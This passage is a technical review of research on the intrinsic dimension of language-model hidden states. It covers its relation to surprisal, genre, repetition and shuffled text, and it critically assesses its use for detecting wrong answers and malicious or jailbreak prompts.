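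None of these arguments rules out a correlation in trained models, as Pedashenko and colleagues accept. Doubling the logits for every text would lower the entropy of each but might leave their ranking by entropy largely unchanged. Training also fixes the scale of the logits, because next-token distributions that are too concentrated or too spread out raise the loss. The correlation then depends on how a particular model arranges its representations of particular texts, and it may differ between models, layers and kinds of text.

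The early layers also need a separate explanation, since surprisal depends on the last layer's output. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that the log ID of an internal layer has a correlation above 0.6 with that of the last layer, but this doesn't guarantee that an early layer's dimension correlates with entropy. If the early layer's dimension had a correlation of 0.6 with the last layer's, and the last layer's had a correlation of 0.6 with entropy, the correlation between the early layer's dimension and entropy could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It would be 0.36 if the last layer's dimension were the only link.

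A test with intermediate predictions reveals a gap in the explanation. Viswanathan and colleagues used the tuned lens, which trains a linear map with an offset for each layer so that the model's output step can turn that layer's hidden states into a prediction close to the final one. They computed the average entropy of these predictions at every layer and correlated it with the layer's log ID. If dimension governs entropy through a linear map and a softmax, this correlation should also be positive.

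The correlation between intrinsic dimension and the uncertainty of the tuned lens's intermediate predictions was above 0.5 from the early layers in three GPT-2 models and from the middle layers in four Pythia models. In Llama and OPT, it became positive only in the late layers, and in Llama it fell to about −0.5 around layer 20. At that depth, texts with higher intrinsic dimension had less uncertain intermediate predictions, even though they had higher surprisal at the output. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain this result. The uncertainty measured by the tuned lens therefore does not explain the link between dimension and final surprisal in Llama's middle layers.

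### Genre as a common cause

The Pile mixes prose with computer code and other material that differs greatly in how predictable it is. If code has both lower dimension and lower surprisal than prose, a collection of the two will show a positive correlation even if dimension and surprisal are uncorrelated within each genre. In that case, if genre accounts for 60% of the variance in each measure, the overall correlation will be 0.6.

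Genre affects dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues examined 172,750 texts of at least 150 tokens each, written by people and by language models. Their estimator, persistent homology dimension, uses the shortest network of lines that joins all the points in a cloud. In d dimensions, its length grows as n^((d−1)/d) for n points, so the rate of growth gives d. The average dimension was about 7.5 to 8 for scientific writing, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for opinion, forum posts and fiction.

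In the same texts, dimension correlated clearly with cross-entropy loss, but only weakly after the loss was divided by text length. The meaning of this result depends on whether the original loss was a total or an average. If it was the total over all tokens, dividing by length gives the average surprisal, and the result contradicts the prompt-level correlation. If it was already an average, dividing again makes the measure depend on text length, so a weak correlation is hard to interpret. The texts also varied in length, unlike the 1,024-token texts of Viswanathan and colleagues, and short texts give noisier dimension estimates.

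*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) comes closest to a test within one genre. It uses the first 20,000 tokens of each of the 60 longest articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For each article, it computes a correlation dimension, which measures how fast the share of pairs of points within a given distance grows with that distance. The points are the model's vectors of next-token log-probabilities rather than its hidden states. A log-probability vector is the logit vector with the same number subtracted from every entry, so the test comes close to the step where Viswanathan and colleagues locate the link with entropy.

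Across the 60 articles, the correlation between dimension and perplexity in Qwen2.5-32B was −0.01. The article on Levinas had the highest perplexity, 15.92, but a lower dimension (5.96) than the article on egalitarianism (7.07), which had the lowest perplexity, 3.14. These perplexities correspond to about 4.0 and 1.7 bits per token, so a narrow range of surprisal doesn't explain the result. With 60 articles, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.26 to 0.24, which excludes a correlation near 0.6.

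This seriously challenges the view that the link is a general property of the softmax. It doesn't refute the correlation for hidden states, because the points, estimator, model and text length all differ. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also report a correlation dimension of about 5 for Python, Java and C, against about 6.5 for the encyclopedia. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, so mixing the two would raise the overall correlation between dimension and surprise.

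The paper gives correlations only for the whole collection of 2,244 texts. A simple check would be to repeat the analysis within each source of the Pile. If the correlation stayed near 0.6 among scientific papers and also among web pages, genre could not be its main cause.

### Repetition as a common cause

Repetition could also produce the correlation. A repeated phrase is easier to predict, so its tokens have lower surprisal. Their representations also lie close to those of their earlier occurrences, which can lower the estimated dimension.

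Pedashenko and colleagues found that tokens whose nearest neighbour was another occurrence of the same token were, on average, closer to that neighbour than other tokens were to theirs. They also found that, in human texts, intrinsic dimension correlated positively with the variety of function words (0.49) and negatively with the overlap of content words between adjacent sentences (−0.40).

They also generated texts from 1,000 prompts at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more frequent. With the base version of Qwen3-8B, which often repeats itself at low temperatures, the dimension rose steeply up to a temperature of 0.8 and then levelled off. With the version trained to follow instructions, which repeats itself much less, the dimension still rose, but slowly and almost linearly. Repetition therefore seems to explain much, but probably not all, of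 the effect of temperature in the base model.

In a smaller experiment, Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write normal and deliberately bad answers to twenty general questions. They measured both quantities with another model, Falcon3-10B:

| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |

Repetition lowered both perplexity and the estimated dimension, as expected if the two share a common cause. Incoherence raised perplexity but lowered the dimension, so the two can also move in opposite directions.

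Some evidence suggests that repetition isn't the whole explanation. Across the data sets of Cheng and colleagues, dimension correlated with the number of distinct tokens (0.50) and with the entropy of their frequencies (0.44), but neither measure correlated positively with perplexity. Vocabulary therefore can't explain the correlation between dimension and perplexity across data sets. Repetition may still explain the correlation within a text, where repeated words lie in the same cloud and serve as each other's neighbours. A researcher could test this by keeping only one occurrence of each token in the cloud and checking whether dimension still correlates with surprisal.

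### Sentence pairs with matched wording

Comparing nearly identical sentences avoids most differences in genre and vocabulary. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* compares simpler and harder versions of English sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one pair of data sets, the sentences join four short clauses with either "and" or "that", so they share almost every word but differ in how deeply the clauses are nested. In another pair, a relative clause comes either at the end of the sentence or in the middle, where it separates the subject from its verb. In a third, it is either clear or ambiguous which noun a relative clause describes.

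The harder version had higher surprisal per token in every model and comparison. The study then used TwoNN to measure the dimension of each data set from the last tokens of its sentences. Nested clauses had a higher dimension than joined ones from about the middle layers onwards. Ambiguous sentences tended to have a higher dimension than clear ones, though the difference was small.

The sentences with a clause in the middle had the higher dimension only up to the layers where the dimension of ordinary text peaks. After that the two curves merged, and in four of the six models the simpler sentences had the higher dimension. A sentence's surprisal doesn't depend on the layer, so it can't account for a difference that changes sign between layers. The study's structural explanation is that the last token is inside the relative clause in the simpler version but comes after it in the harder version.

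These are the best-controlled comparisons of the two quantities so far, and they mostly agree with the positive relation. But they compare groups of sentences using each sentence's last token, so they measure the intrinsic dimension of a dataset rather than the dimension within a text.

### From texts to tokens

A correlation between texts doesn't imply one between tokens. Suppose that two texts have three tokens each:

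| | LID | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 8, 10, 12 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Text B | 18, 20, 22 | 5, 4, 3 |

Text B has the higher average on both measures (20 and 4, compared with 10 and 2), so the measures are positively related across texts. Within each text, however, the token with the highest LID has the lowest surprisal.

There seems to be no published test of whether tokens with high surprisal also have high LID, and the explanation through logits and entropy doesn't predict that they would. A token's entropy depends only on its own logits, while its LID depends on how other points are arranged around it. Two tokens at opposite ends of a cloud of points can therefore have the same LID but very different entropies.

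A test would require choosing which hidden state to pair with each token's surprisal. In "The capital of France is Paris", the model computes the probability of "Paris" from the hidden state at "is". The surprisal of "Paris" could therefore be compared with the LID at "is", or with the LID at "Paris", after the model has read the word. These comparisons test different hypotheses, since a high LID before the word might reflect uncertainty, while a high LID after it might reflect how the model processes an unexpected word.

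Contextual entropy would be useful in such a test because the surprisal of a single token depends partly on chance. If a model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the surprisal is 0.15 bits or 3.3 bits depending on which one the author wrote, although the model's hidden state before the word is the same in both cases. Comparing different occurrences of the same word would control for the word's identity. A large reference cloud drawn from a corpus might allow the estimate to use more neighbours than a single text does, which would reduce its sampling error.

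### What dimension adds to entropy

There would be little reason to compute intrinsic dimension if it only tracked surprisal, which the model's probabilities give directly. Viswanathan and colleagues partly test whether it does with two classifiers for malicious prompts, some of which are jailbreaks that try to make a model ignore its safety rules. One classifier uses the prompt-level intrinsic dimension at each layer of Llama, and the other uses the tuned-lens entropy.

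The main results use prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens from three collections, with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless prompts in each. A second set of results divides prompts by length. The table gives the accuracy of the dimension classifier first and that of the entropy classifier second, in per cent:

| Tokens per prompt | "Malicious" data | "Jailbreak" data | "Attack" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 79 / 97 | 60 / 94 | 89 / 96 |
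| 200–300 | 85 / 98 | 68 / 93 | 89 / 97 |
| 300–400 | 87 / 97 | 59 / 88 | 89 / 97 |
| 400–500 | 91 / 97 | 68 / 98 | 88 / 97 |
| 500–600 | 97 / 92 | none given | 97 / 88 |
| 500–1,000 (main results) | 94 / 96 | 92 / 65 | 90 / 98 |

In the main results, entropy does slightly better than dimension on the malicious data and clearly better on the attack data. Dimension does better only on the jailbreak data, by 92% to 65%, which is the paper's best evidence that dimension contains information that entropy lacks.

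But the results by length rank the two measures the other way round on the same jailbreak data. Entropy is more accurate in all four length groups, by 25 to 34 points. The largest gap is 94% to 60%, for prompts of 100 to 200 tokens. The groups contain shorter prompts than the main results, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other. Still, entropy's accuracy would have to drop by 33 points and dimension's rise by 24 between prompts of 400 to 500 tokens and the longer ones in the main results. Longer texts do give better dimension estimates, but that can't explain why entropy would get so much worse. The paper doesn't discuss the reversal. Different selections of prompts or a mistake in one of the tables could be responsible.

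The ranking also reverses in the other two collections at 500 to 600 tokens, where dimension leads by 5 and 9 points, although entropy leads in the main results. Small differences between the classifiers therefore mean little. In the attack data, the harmless texts came from the Pile and the attacks came from elsewhere, so either classifier could partly be separating texts by source instead of intent.

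Viswanathan and colleagues describe intrinsic dimension and entropy as complementary, but comparing separate classifiers for each can't establish this, because they can reach the same accuracy by making the same mistakes or different ones. A classifier trained on both measures, tested on new prompts of the same length and from the same sources, would show whether adding dimension improves on entropy alone.

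## Checking the estimate against shuffled and corrupted text

Comparing different texts does not control for genre or vocabulary. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by altering a text and measuring it again, since the altered version can keep the same words. They have shuffled tokens, replaced words and added typing errors to see how the dimension of the hidden states changes.

### Shuffling a text in blocks

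Viswanathan and colleagues cut each 1,024-token text into 4^S equal blocks and put the blocks in random order, keeping the order of tokens within each block. The shuffle index S runs from 0, where the whole text is one block, to 5, where each block is one token.

Two metrics measured how much shuffling changed 50 texts. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a text shares with its shuffled version, and BERTScore matches the tokens of the two versions by the similarity of their vectors in a separate language model.

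| S | Blocks | Tokens per block | Four-token sequences left whole | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 256 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 96% | 0.86–0.99 | 0.86–0.90 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 81% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 25% | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 | about 0% | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The fourth column follows from the block sizes, because each cut breaks three four-token sequences. The ranges at S = 2 follow from the fact that both scores fall as S rises. Short phrases mostly stay intact up to S = 3. Even unrelated texts rarely have a BERTScore near zero, so a score of 0.76 after a full shuffle doesn't mean that three quarters of the meaning remains.

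In Llama 3 8B, the prompt-level ID of a scientific paper peaked in the early to middle layers at every value of S, and the peak rose as S increased. Averaged over all 2,244 texts, the peak was also higher after a full shuffle. Six texts, each shuffled into 20 random orders, showed similar behaviour in Llama, Mistral and Pythia. GRIDE, ESS and TLE all gave the same result in Llama. The evidence that a full shuffle raises the peak is therefore broad, but the gradual rise from S = 0 to S = 5 was observed in only one text.

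These three models don't add position vectors at the embedding layer, so shuffling leaves the point cloud at layer 0 unchanged. Any difference in later layers must come from how the model combines the tokens.

The rise need not come from a loss of meaning, though. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but breaks up repeated phrases. If a paper uses "intrinsic dimension" 30 times, a full shuffle puts 30 different words before "dimension", which could move the word's hidden states apart and raise the estimate. This explanation works less well for the rise between S = 0 and S = 3, where most phrases are still intact.

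### Random words and typing errors

Viswanathan and colleagues also replaced 10% to 100% of the words in WikiText passages, in steps of 10%, with random, unrelated words. They kept the word order the same and measured the prompt-level ID in Llama at three GRIDE scales.

The average dimension rose at all three scales as more words were replaced with random ones, and the rise was already visible at 10% replacement. The largest differences were in layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29. In most layers the increase levelled off once 40% to 60% of the words had been replaced. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that the dimension varies with the degree of semantic coherence, and that replacement leaves the syntactic structure intact.

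Both conclusions are open to doubt. The new words are described as random and unrelated, but not as matched by part of speech. Replacement can therefore put a verb in place of a noun, which damages the syntax as well as the meaning, and at 100% replacement none of the original words remain. Unlike shuffling, random replacement also adds new words to the text, so fewer tokens have neighbours that are occurrences of the same word.

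The plateau in dimension could also reflect surprisal. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, corrupted WikiText passages in six ways and measured both surprisal and dimension. When they replaced random tokens in GPT-2's input, average surprisal rose from 3.9 nats to 8.6 at 30% replacement, but only to 10.2 at 50%. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Surprisal therefore rises more slowly in the same range where the dimension levels off, although the two results come from different models.

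Chan and colleagues estimated dimension with TwoNN, taking each token's neighbours from the same batch of 128-token inputs. In GPT-2, random tokens raised the dimension most. Replacing 30% of words with synonyms changed it comparatively little, but surprisal rose to 5.4 nats. Typing errors at rates of 30% or more lowered the dimension in GPT-2's early layers, even though surprisal rose to about 7 nats. This may be because misspelt words break into short fragments, many of which recur. The early layers of two Qwen2.5 models didn't show the same drop.

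Corruption therefore doesn't always raise the dimension, and higher surprisal isn't enough to raise it in every layer. Surprisal and dimension did rise together in another experiment, though. Chan and colleagues used the HotFlip attack to find replacement tokens that increase GPT-2's loss as much as possible, then compared them with random tokens in the same positions. At 30% replacement, surprisal was 11.0 nats with the chosen tokens and 8.5 with the random ones, and the chosen tokens raised the dimension more. The number and position of the changes can't explain this difference, but the attack may also favour unusual tokens, which could contribute to it.

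### The opposite result for last tokens

Shuffling has the opposite effect when the estimate uses only the last token of each text. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three corpora: novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile. They ran the sequences through five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and used GRIDE to estimate dimension in groups of 10,000 sequences.

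For intact text, the dimension had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where it ran from about layer 17 to 23. All five models had another, usually smaller peak near the last layer. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in a corpus before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, and in Pythia the peak grew during training.

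Cheng and colleagues interpret the main peak as the phase in which a model first forms an abstract representation of its input. They support this with several kinds of evidence:

- Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states became worse at recovering sentence length and the presence of particular words as the layers passed through the peak.
- Classifiers that detect swapped words, an out-of-place word or clauses in an implausible order reached their best accuracy, or close to it, during the peak.
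- Sequences that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, while different models largely agreed on which sequences were neighbours at the peak.
- Models whose peak began earlier tended to have lower surprisal (a Spearman correlation of 0.65 across 15 combinations of model and corpus).

The classifiers for grammar and meaning generally stayed accurate after the dimension fell. The peak may therefore mark where this information first becomes available, but its height doesn't measure how much of that information a layer contains. Cheng and colleagues leave a causal test to future work.

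They chose the GRIDE scale separately for intact and shuffled text, and the two scales differed in 12 of the 15 combinations, sometimes by a factor of four. This difference in scale probably doesn't explain the drop, since halving or doubling the scale had little effect in their checks. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) also found the same drop with TwoNN, whose scale is fixed.

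Lee and colleagues generated 17-word sentences with 12 slots, each filled from its own list of 50 words. All 12 choices were independent in one data set, while in another the slots were tied together in groups of four, leaving three independent choices. In trained Pythia models, the dimension of the last-token representations was about 25 higher for the data set with 12 independent choices. Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered the dimension for both data sets and left little difference between them. This effect appeared after about 1,000 training steps, just before the models' language skills began to improve quickly.

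Shuffling also changes which word comes last, which could affect dataset-level estimates because they depend on vocabulary. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, kept the last token the same by ending every sequence with a full stop and shuffling only the words before it. Ordered text still tended to occupy more dimensions than shuffled text. However, they used the participation ratio, which measures how many straight directions share the variance, rather than a nearest-neighbour estimate. Lee and colleagues found that another linear measure, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, rose after shuffling. That measure gives much more weight than the participation ratio to directions with very little variance. The drop in last-token dimension after shuffling is therefore well supported for nearest-neighbour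 estimates, but not for every measure of dimension.

### How both results can hold

Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the higher dimension of shuffled text to the loss of shared meaning. They cite Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio (2024), *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data*, who estimate how many independent coordinates are needed to describe binary data. That number is lower when the data's original coordinates are correlated. If token representations in a coherent text are correlated because the tokens share a subject, shuffling could weaken the correlations and raise the dimension.

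The argument that the last tokens of shuffled texts have a lower dimension because they share less meaning is less convincing, since it contradicts the principle applied within a text.

Work by Cheng and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues suggests a better explanation. Coherent texts differ in subject, structure and tone, so their last tokens, which reflect the whole text, can differ in many ways. If the model can extract few such features from shuffled words, the last tokens of shuffled texts differ in fewer ways. The comparison is different within a single text, because the tokens of a coherent passage draw on much the same context, whereas each token of a shuffled text follows its own unrelated string of words.

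Viswanathan and colleagues tested the reversal but not its cause. They took 20-token passages from the same 2,244 texts, shuffled the tokens within each passage and computed the dimension of the last tokens in Llama. The intact passages had the more prominent peak, whereas within a single long text the shuffled version did. The reversal therefore occurs even when the corpus, model and estimator are the same. The lengths still differed (20 tokens versus 1,024), but Cheng and colleagues got very similar results when they extended some of their sequences to 128 tokens.

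The part about shared context has some indirect support. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average cosine similarity between last tokens of different texts, which measures how closely their vectors align, changed little across layers. They contrast this with an earlier finding by Viswanathan and colleagues that tokens of the same text become more similar in Llama, which they expect because the model updates those tokens together. But similar directions don't imply a low dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer's comparison uses only intact text.

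Researchers could test the effect of shared meaning directly by varying it without shuffling words. If a common subject keeps the prompt-level ID low, a long text built from sentences in unrelated documents should have a higher ID. In a second test, last tokens from passages on a single subject should have a lower dimension than last tokens from passages on many subjects.

### Separating syntax, meaning and surprisal

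A full shuffle destroys syntax and meaning, raises surprisal and produces text unlike most of the training data. The shuffling test can't show which of these effects the dimension tracks. Even the closely matched sentences in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* don't separate structure from surprisal, because the harder sentences had both more structure and higher surprisal.

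*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses text conditions that would suit a better test of dimension, although it measures agreement between models instead. It gives one model intact sentences and another model an altered version, then measures how well their representations agree. The agreement was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 for paraphrases, 0.22 for scrambled sentences and 0.21 for word lists. In the first layer, however, agreement was higher for scrambled sentences than for paraphrases, so early layers seem to reflect the words more than their order.

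A fuller control could compare these versions of each text, all cut to 1,024 tokens:

| Version | Syntax | Meaning | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept | Low |
| Paraphrase | Kept | Kept | Similar to the original |
| Words swapped for others of the same part of speech | Kept | Lost | High |
| Full shuffle | Lost | Lost | High |
| Second copy of the full shuffle | Lost | Lost | Low |

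For the swapped version, the researcher would replace every occurrence of a word with the same substitute, one about as common in the language as the original. This would preserve the pattern of repetition that random replacement destroys.

The last version separates surprisal from the other factors. The input is two consecutive copies of a shuffled text, and the point cloud contains only the tokens of the second copy. Transformers have attention heads that attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so the model should predict most of the second copy correctly even though the text has no syntax or coherent meaning. If the second copy's dimension fell to the level of the original text, surprisal would be the likely cause of the rise under shuffling, but if it stayed as high as in the first copy, surprisal couldn't be the main cause. Repeating the original text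 in the same way would show how much repetition alone changes the dimension.

Familiarity needs a separate test because the second copy is still an unusual kind of text. A researcher could train a small model on shuffled text and compare it with one trained on ordinary text. If unfamiliarity causes the rise, the model trained on shuffled text should not show it.

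## Scoring the correctness of answers

A correctness score has to work on a single answer, whereas the evidence on surprisal and shuffling concerns whole texts or collections of texts. Yin and colleagues proposed LID as a correctness score in 2024. They estimate it at the last token of an answer, relative to the last tokens of other answers, and treat a high value as a sign of error.

### From a question to a score

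They tested the idea on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B with four sets of questions. For TriviaQA and HotpotQA the model has to answer from memory, while CoQA and TydiQA supply a passage that contains the answer. For each set they took 2,000 questions and went through these steps:

1. Put the question into a short prompt and let the model write an answer.
2. Save the hidden state of the answer's last token at each layer.
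3. At each layer, estimate the LID of every answer from its 500 nearest neighbours among the other answers' last tokens.
4. Add up the LIDs of all the answers at each layer, find the layer with the largest total, and use the layer after it.
5. Rank the answers by their LID at that layer, with the highest as the most suspect.

They ran this with the plain MLE and with GeoMLE, the version that corrects for curvature and uneven density.

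The layer rule comes from a pattern in the results. The total LID rose through the early layers and fell in the later ones, and the AUROC followed a similar curve one or two layers behind. If the total is highest at layer 14, for example, the rule selects layer 15. Yin and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers collect information and that it takes about one more layer to convert it into something that indicates truth, but they didn't test this.

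The rule needs no labelled answers, which makes it easy to apply to new questions. However, the researchers noticed the lag on the same four data sets they used to evaluate the method, so the published scores may be slightly better than the rule would achieve on other data sets.

### What counts as correct

An answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is at least 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the answer has m words and the reference has n words, the usual form of the score is 2L/(m + n).

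One of the TriviaQA questions asks who played the title role in the Flint films. The reference answer is "James Coburn", and possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Coburn | 2 | 1.00 | Correct |
| John Cusack | 0 | 0.00 | Wrong |
| James Garner | 1 | 0.50 | Correct |
| The part of Flint was played by James Coburn | 2 | 0.36 | Wrong |

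The last two labels are mistakes. With a two-word reference, any answer of seven or more words counts as wrong, even if it includes the right name. The label therefore depends partly on length, so a score that detects long answers would seem to detect errors.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much such labels matter for detecting hallucinations, or fluent but false output. Three people judged each of 200 answers, chosen to include cases where ROUGE-L and a judging model disagreed. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the judging model's. The paper also tested effective rank, a measure of dimension that counts straight directions. On one set of questions answered by a Mistral model, its AUROC was 0.925 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.678 with the judging model's labels. Simple scores based on answer length did as well as some elaborate detectors.

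That comparison did not include LID, and Yin and colleagues checked other labels on TriviaQA and CoQA. They lowered the ROUGE-L threshold to 0.3, and they also used a model to judge whether the reference answer implies the generated answer. With these labels, GeoMLE had an AUROC of 0.781 on TriviaQA and 0.735 on CoQA for the 7B model, close to the main results of 0.771 and 0.767.

So the result isn't an artefact of ROUGE-L alone. But the second kind of label can also penalise longer answers. "James Coburn" does not imply "James Coburn, in 1966", so an answer that adds a true detail may count as wrong. Comparing only answers with the same number of tokens would show whether length matters.

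### Comparison with other detectors

Yin and colleagues compared LID with several existing methods. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers to the same question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the model's probability was spread over the groups. Predictive entropy is the same measure without the grouping. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states, here with 1,500 correct and 1,500 wrong answers for each data set. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

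These are the average AUROCs over the four data sets, when the prompt contained no example questions:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| LID with GeoMLE | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| LID with MLE | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| SAPLMA | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| P(True) | 0.540 | 0.576 |

LID did best on average, beating semantic entropy by 0.052 for the smaller model and 0.028 for the larger one. LID needs only one answer per question, while semantic entropy needs ten more, but LID also needs a stored collection of other answers.

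Most of this lead disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples, which the paper tried for the two sets without passages:

| Questions | Examples in prompt | 7B: semantic entropy | 7B: GeoMLE | 13B: semantic entropy | 13B: GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.775 |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 0.781 | 0.791 | 0.786 | 0.793 |
| HotpotQA | 0 | 0.664 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.749 |
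| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.781 | 0.769 |

With 2,000 answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.012. The differences in the five-example rows are no larger than that, and semantic entropy scores higher in one of the comparisons. Yin and colleagues take the pattern to mean that LID is more stable, since the entropy methods depend more on the examples. That is fair, but it also means that LID has a clear advantage only on prompts without examples, which are easy to improve.

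Wrong answers have a higher average LID than right ones, as expected. On TriviaQA, the figures for right and wrong answers were 9.4 and 12.4 with MLE, 8.7 and 12.0 with GeoMLE, and 10.1 and 15.5 with TwoNN. The two TwoNN figures must have been computed on right and wrong answers separately, whereas the detection score compares every answer with right and wrong ones together.

The average LIDs of right and wrong answers differ by three dimensions, but the LIDs of individual answers overlap a lot. The 7B model got 66% of the TriviaQA questions right, so 1,000 answers would include 340 wrong ones. We can estimate the overlap by assuming that the LIDs of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with the AUROC of 0.771 that GeoMLE reached on this dataset. A cut-off that flags 80% of the wrong answers would then catch 272 of them, but it would also flag about 276 right ones.

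The results have not been easy to reproduce. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs close to chance for LID on most of their data sets.

### The mixing hypothesis

Yin and colleagues attribute the higher LID of wrong answers to a mixture of human and model text. Ma and colleagues had made a similar argument about adversarial images. An adversarial image lies just outside the region of ordinary images, so its neighbours probably come from more than one manifold. Together, these neighbours span more directions than any single manifold does. The argument applies to language models only if their right answers resemble human text more closely than their wrong ones do.

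One experiment on TriviaQA compares human reference answers with the model's wrong answers to the same questions, token by token, using another set of complete correct answers as the point cloud. The reference answers had a lower average LID at every stage, and it fell sharply near the end. But the two groups differ in author as well as correctness. Many reference answers have a distinctive style, such as "DR JOSEF VENGLOS" in capitals, which other reference answers may share. Comparing the model's right answers with its wrong ones would remove the difference in author.

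A second experiment creates the mixture deliberately. The researchers gave the model the first part of a correct answer and let it write the rest. They published five cases with the LID of every token. These are the values at the last token, which is the one that the method uses:

| Question | Reference answer | Model's wrong answer | Mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor in the Flint films | James Coburn: 4.79 | John Cusack: 5.05 | James Garner: 6.98 |
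| Manager of Aston Villa and Celtic | DR JOSEF VENGLOS: 5.74 | 1970s Celtic manager Jock Stein.: 6.87 | DR JOSEF SMEDA: 7.46 |
| Vehicle with the licence plate SCV 1 | The Popemobile: 6.72 | 007's Aston Martin DB5: 6.70 | The Black Pearl: 7.86 |
| Butler in a J. M. Barrie play | THE ADMIRABLE CRICHTON: 5.41 | Jeeves: 6.43 | THE ADMIRABLE BERTIEL: 7.29 |
| Invention of Whitcomb Judson | ZIP fastener: 6.47 | The sewing machine: 7.49 | ZIP PER1: 9.05 |

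The mixed answer has the highest final LID in all five cases, as the hypothesis predicts. But all five mixed answers are also wrong, so their high LID could be due to mixing or to error. Some, such as "BERTIEL" and "PER1", are also hardly words. A comparison with mixed answers that the model completed correctly is missing. Those answers should also have high LID if mixing raises it, but low LID if error does.

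The model's wrong answer has a higher final LID than the reference answer in four of the five cases. The exception is the case where the right answer is the Popemobile. Its four tokens have LIDs of 9.00, 9.23, 9.53 and 6.72, while the eleven tokens of the wrong answer, "007's Aston Martin DB5", start at 9.50 and end at 6.70, so by this measure the right answer is very slightly more suspect. If these estimates used 500 neighbours, as the main experiments did, each has a standard error of about 0.3, and sampling error could easily explain both this difference and the gap of 0.26 between Coburn and Cusack. It is unlikely to explain the gaps in the other three cases, which are just over 1.

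The values before the last token don't show where an answer goes wrong. The second-to-last token of "THE ADMIRABLE CRICHTON" has an LID of 12.58, although the answer is right, while no token of "Jeeves" exceeds 10.51. Averaging over each answer's tokens gives 9.1 for Crichton and 8.6 for Jeeves, which reverses their ranking. The ranking of the zip fastener and the sewing machine also reverses. Across the five questions, the mixed answer has the highest average only once.

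The reference answers in these examples stand out for their larger drop in LID at the end. From the second-to-last token to the last, LID falls by an average of 5.0 for reference answers, 2.5 for the model's wrong answers and 0.1 for the mixed ones. If the point cloud holds the last tokens of complete correct answers, as the paper's description suggests, a low LID may partly reflect that the token looks like a normal ending. Cutting correct answers short would test this, since the answers would still be true but unfinished.

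### Neighbours from another data set

Yin and colleagues also scored the answers in each data set against a point cloud from each of the others. The results below match the MLE scores for the 13B model where the two sets are the same:

| Answers scored | Neighbours from TriviaQA | Neighbours from HotpotQA | Neighbours from TydiQA | Neighbours from CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.747 |
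| HotpotQA | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
| TydiQA | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.751 |
| CoQA | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.763 |

The average AUROC was 0.751 with neighbours from the same set and 0.740 with neighbours from a different set. In three of the twelve combinations, neighbours from the different set gave a higher AUROC. A user could therefore use a collection of answers to old questions to score answers to new ones.

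The paper links the improvements to reference sets on which the model is more accurate. That fits the two improvements that came from CoQA, where the 13B model got 62% right, compared with 33% on HotpotQA and 50% on TydiQA. It doesn't fit the largest improvement, which came from using TydiQA answers as the reference set for TriviaQA, where the model got 72% right. Given that accuracy, TriviaQA answers should have been the best reference set, but they lowered the score on every other set.

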